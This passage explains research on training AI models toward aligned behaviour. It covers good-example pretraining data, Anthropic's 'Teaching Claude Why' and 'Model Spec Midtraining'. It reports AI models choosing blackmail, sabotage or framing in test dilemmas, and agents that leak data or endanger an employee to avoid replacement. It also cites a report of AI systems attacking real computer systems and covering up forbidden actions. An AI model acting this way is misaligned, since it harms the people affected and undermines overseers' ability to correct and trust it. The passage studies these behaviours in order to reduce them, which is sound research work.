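The added documents made up only about 1% of the tokens. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, which required replacing 9% of the pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples show an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained hardly any such decisions.

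Good examples also helped with the textbook questions, so the model had not merely memorised answers. But the same language model wrote both the textbook and article questions, in the same two-option format and about similar dangers, so the textbook questions test generalisation to new questions more than to new kinds of situation. The main experiment used about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 article questions, so it cannot show whether the variety of situations or the number of closely matching examples helped more.

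Much of the difference remained after the models received identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to correct, as with the toxic text.

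The documents can be added late in training. When they appeared only in the last 1%, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout, and training used about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer can therefore try this on an existing model. The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The team trained each version only once, and models of this size cannot carry out the long tasks in which misbehaviour would do the most harm. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful example makes a model misbehave much more widely.

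### Training on reasons after pretraining

Anthropic has tested similar data on much more capable models, but used it after pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started mostly from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their pretrained versions. They measured how often a model chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas where doing so would serve its goal.

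The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions after different kinds of training.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well and reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
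| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user has the ethical problem and the AI only gives advice, so the training data is very different from the test. This data matched the result of the larger set of test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave better results on a wider automated audit of misbehaviour, where training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

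The different situation alone cannot explain the low rate. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Well-reasoned answers therefore seem to account for most of the improvement on the test, with either kind of situation. The choice of situation mattered more on the wider audit, where the close matches failed.

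Kutasov and colleagues also took pretrained models and trained them further on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Another comparison tested variety more directly. The team kept the users' requests the same but varied the background instructions more and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. The model's behaviour on the dilemmas then improved slightly faster. This suggests that variety helps, but the dilemmas also involve tools, so the improvement may have come partly from making the training tasks a little more like the test.

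### How documents change what examples teach

Examples of good behaviour often fit several principles, and documents can influence which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different sets of documents describing an AI's values. In one set, the AI prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, and in the other because they are American. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

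The same two-stage method also worked on a more serious problem, AI agents that cause harm to avoid being replaced. The documents explained why an AI should accept replacement, and the fine-tuning used short conversations. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, gave rates of 48% and 14% respectively. With far more of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so part of the documents' value is that they reduce the number of conversations needed.

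The team also compared two ways of expanding a list of five rules to the same length. One added the reasons for each rule and the other added many more detailed rules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify causing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules.

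Good results on one test do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not improve results on Anthropic's wider audit. The better methods in *Teaching Claude Why* carried over further, but Anthropic could check this only in situations it thought to test. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, and none of these models chose blackmail or sabotage in the fictional dilemmas. Even so, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.
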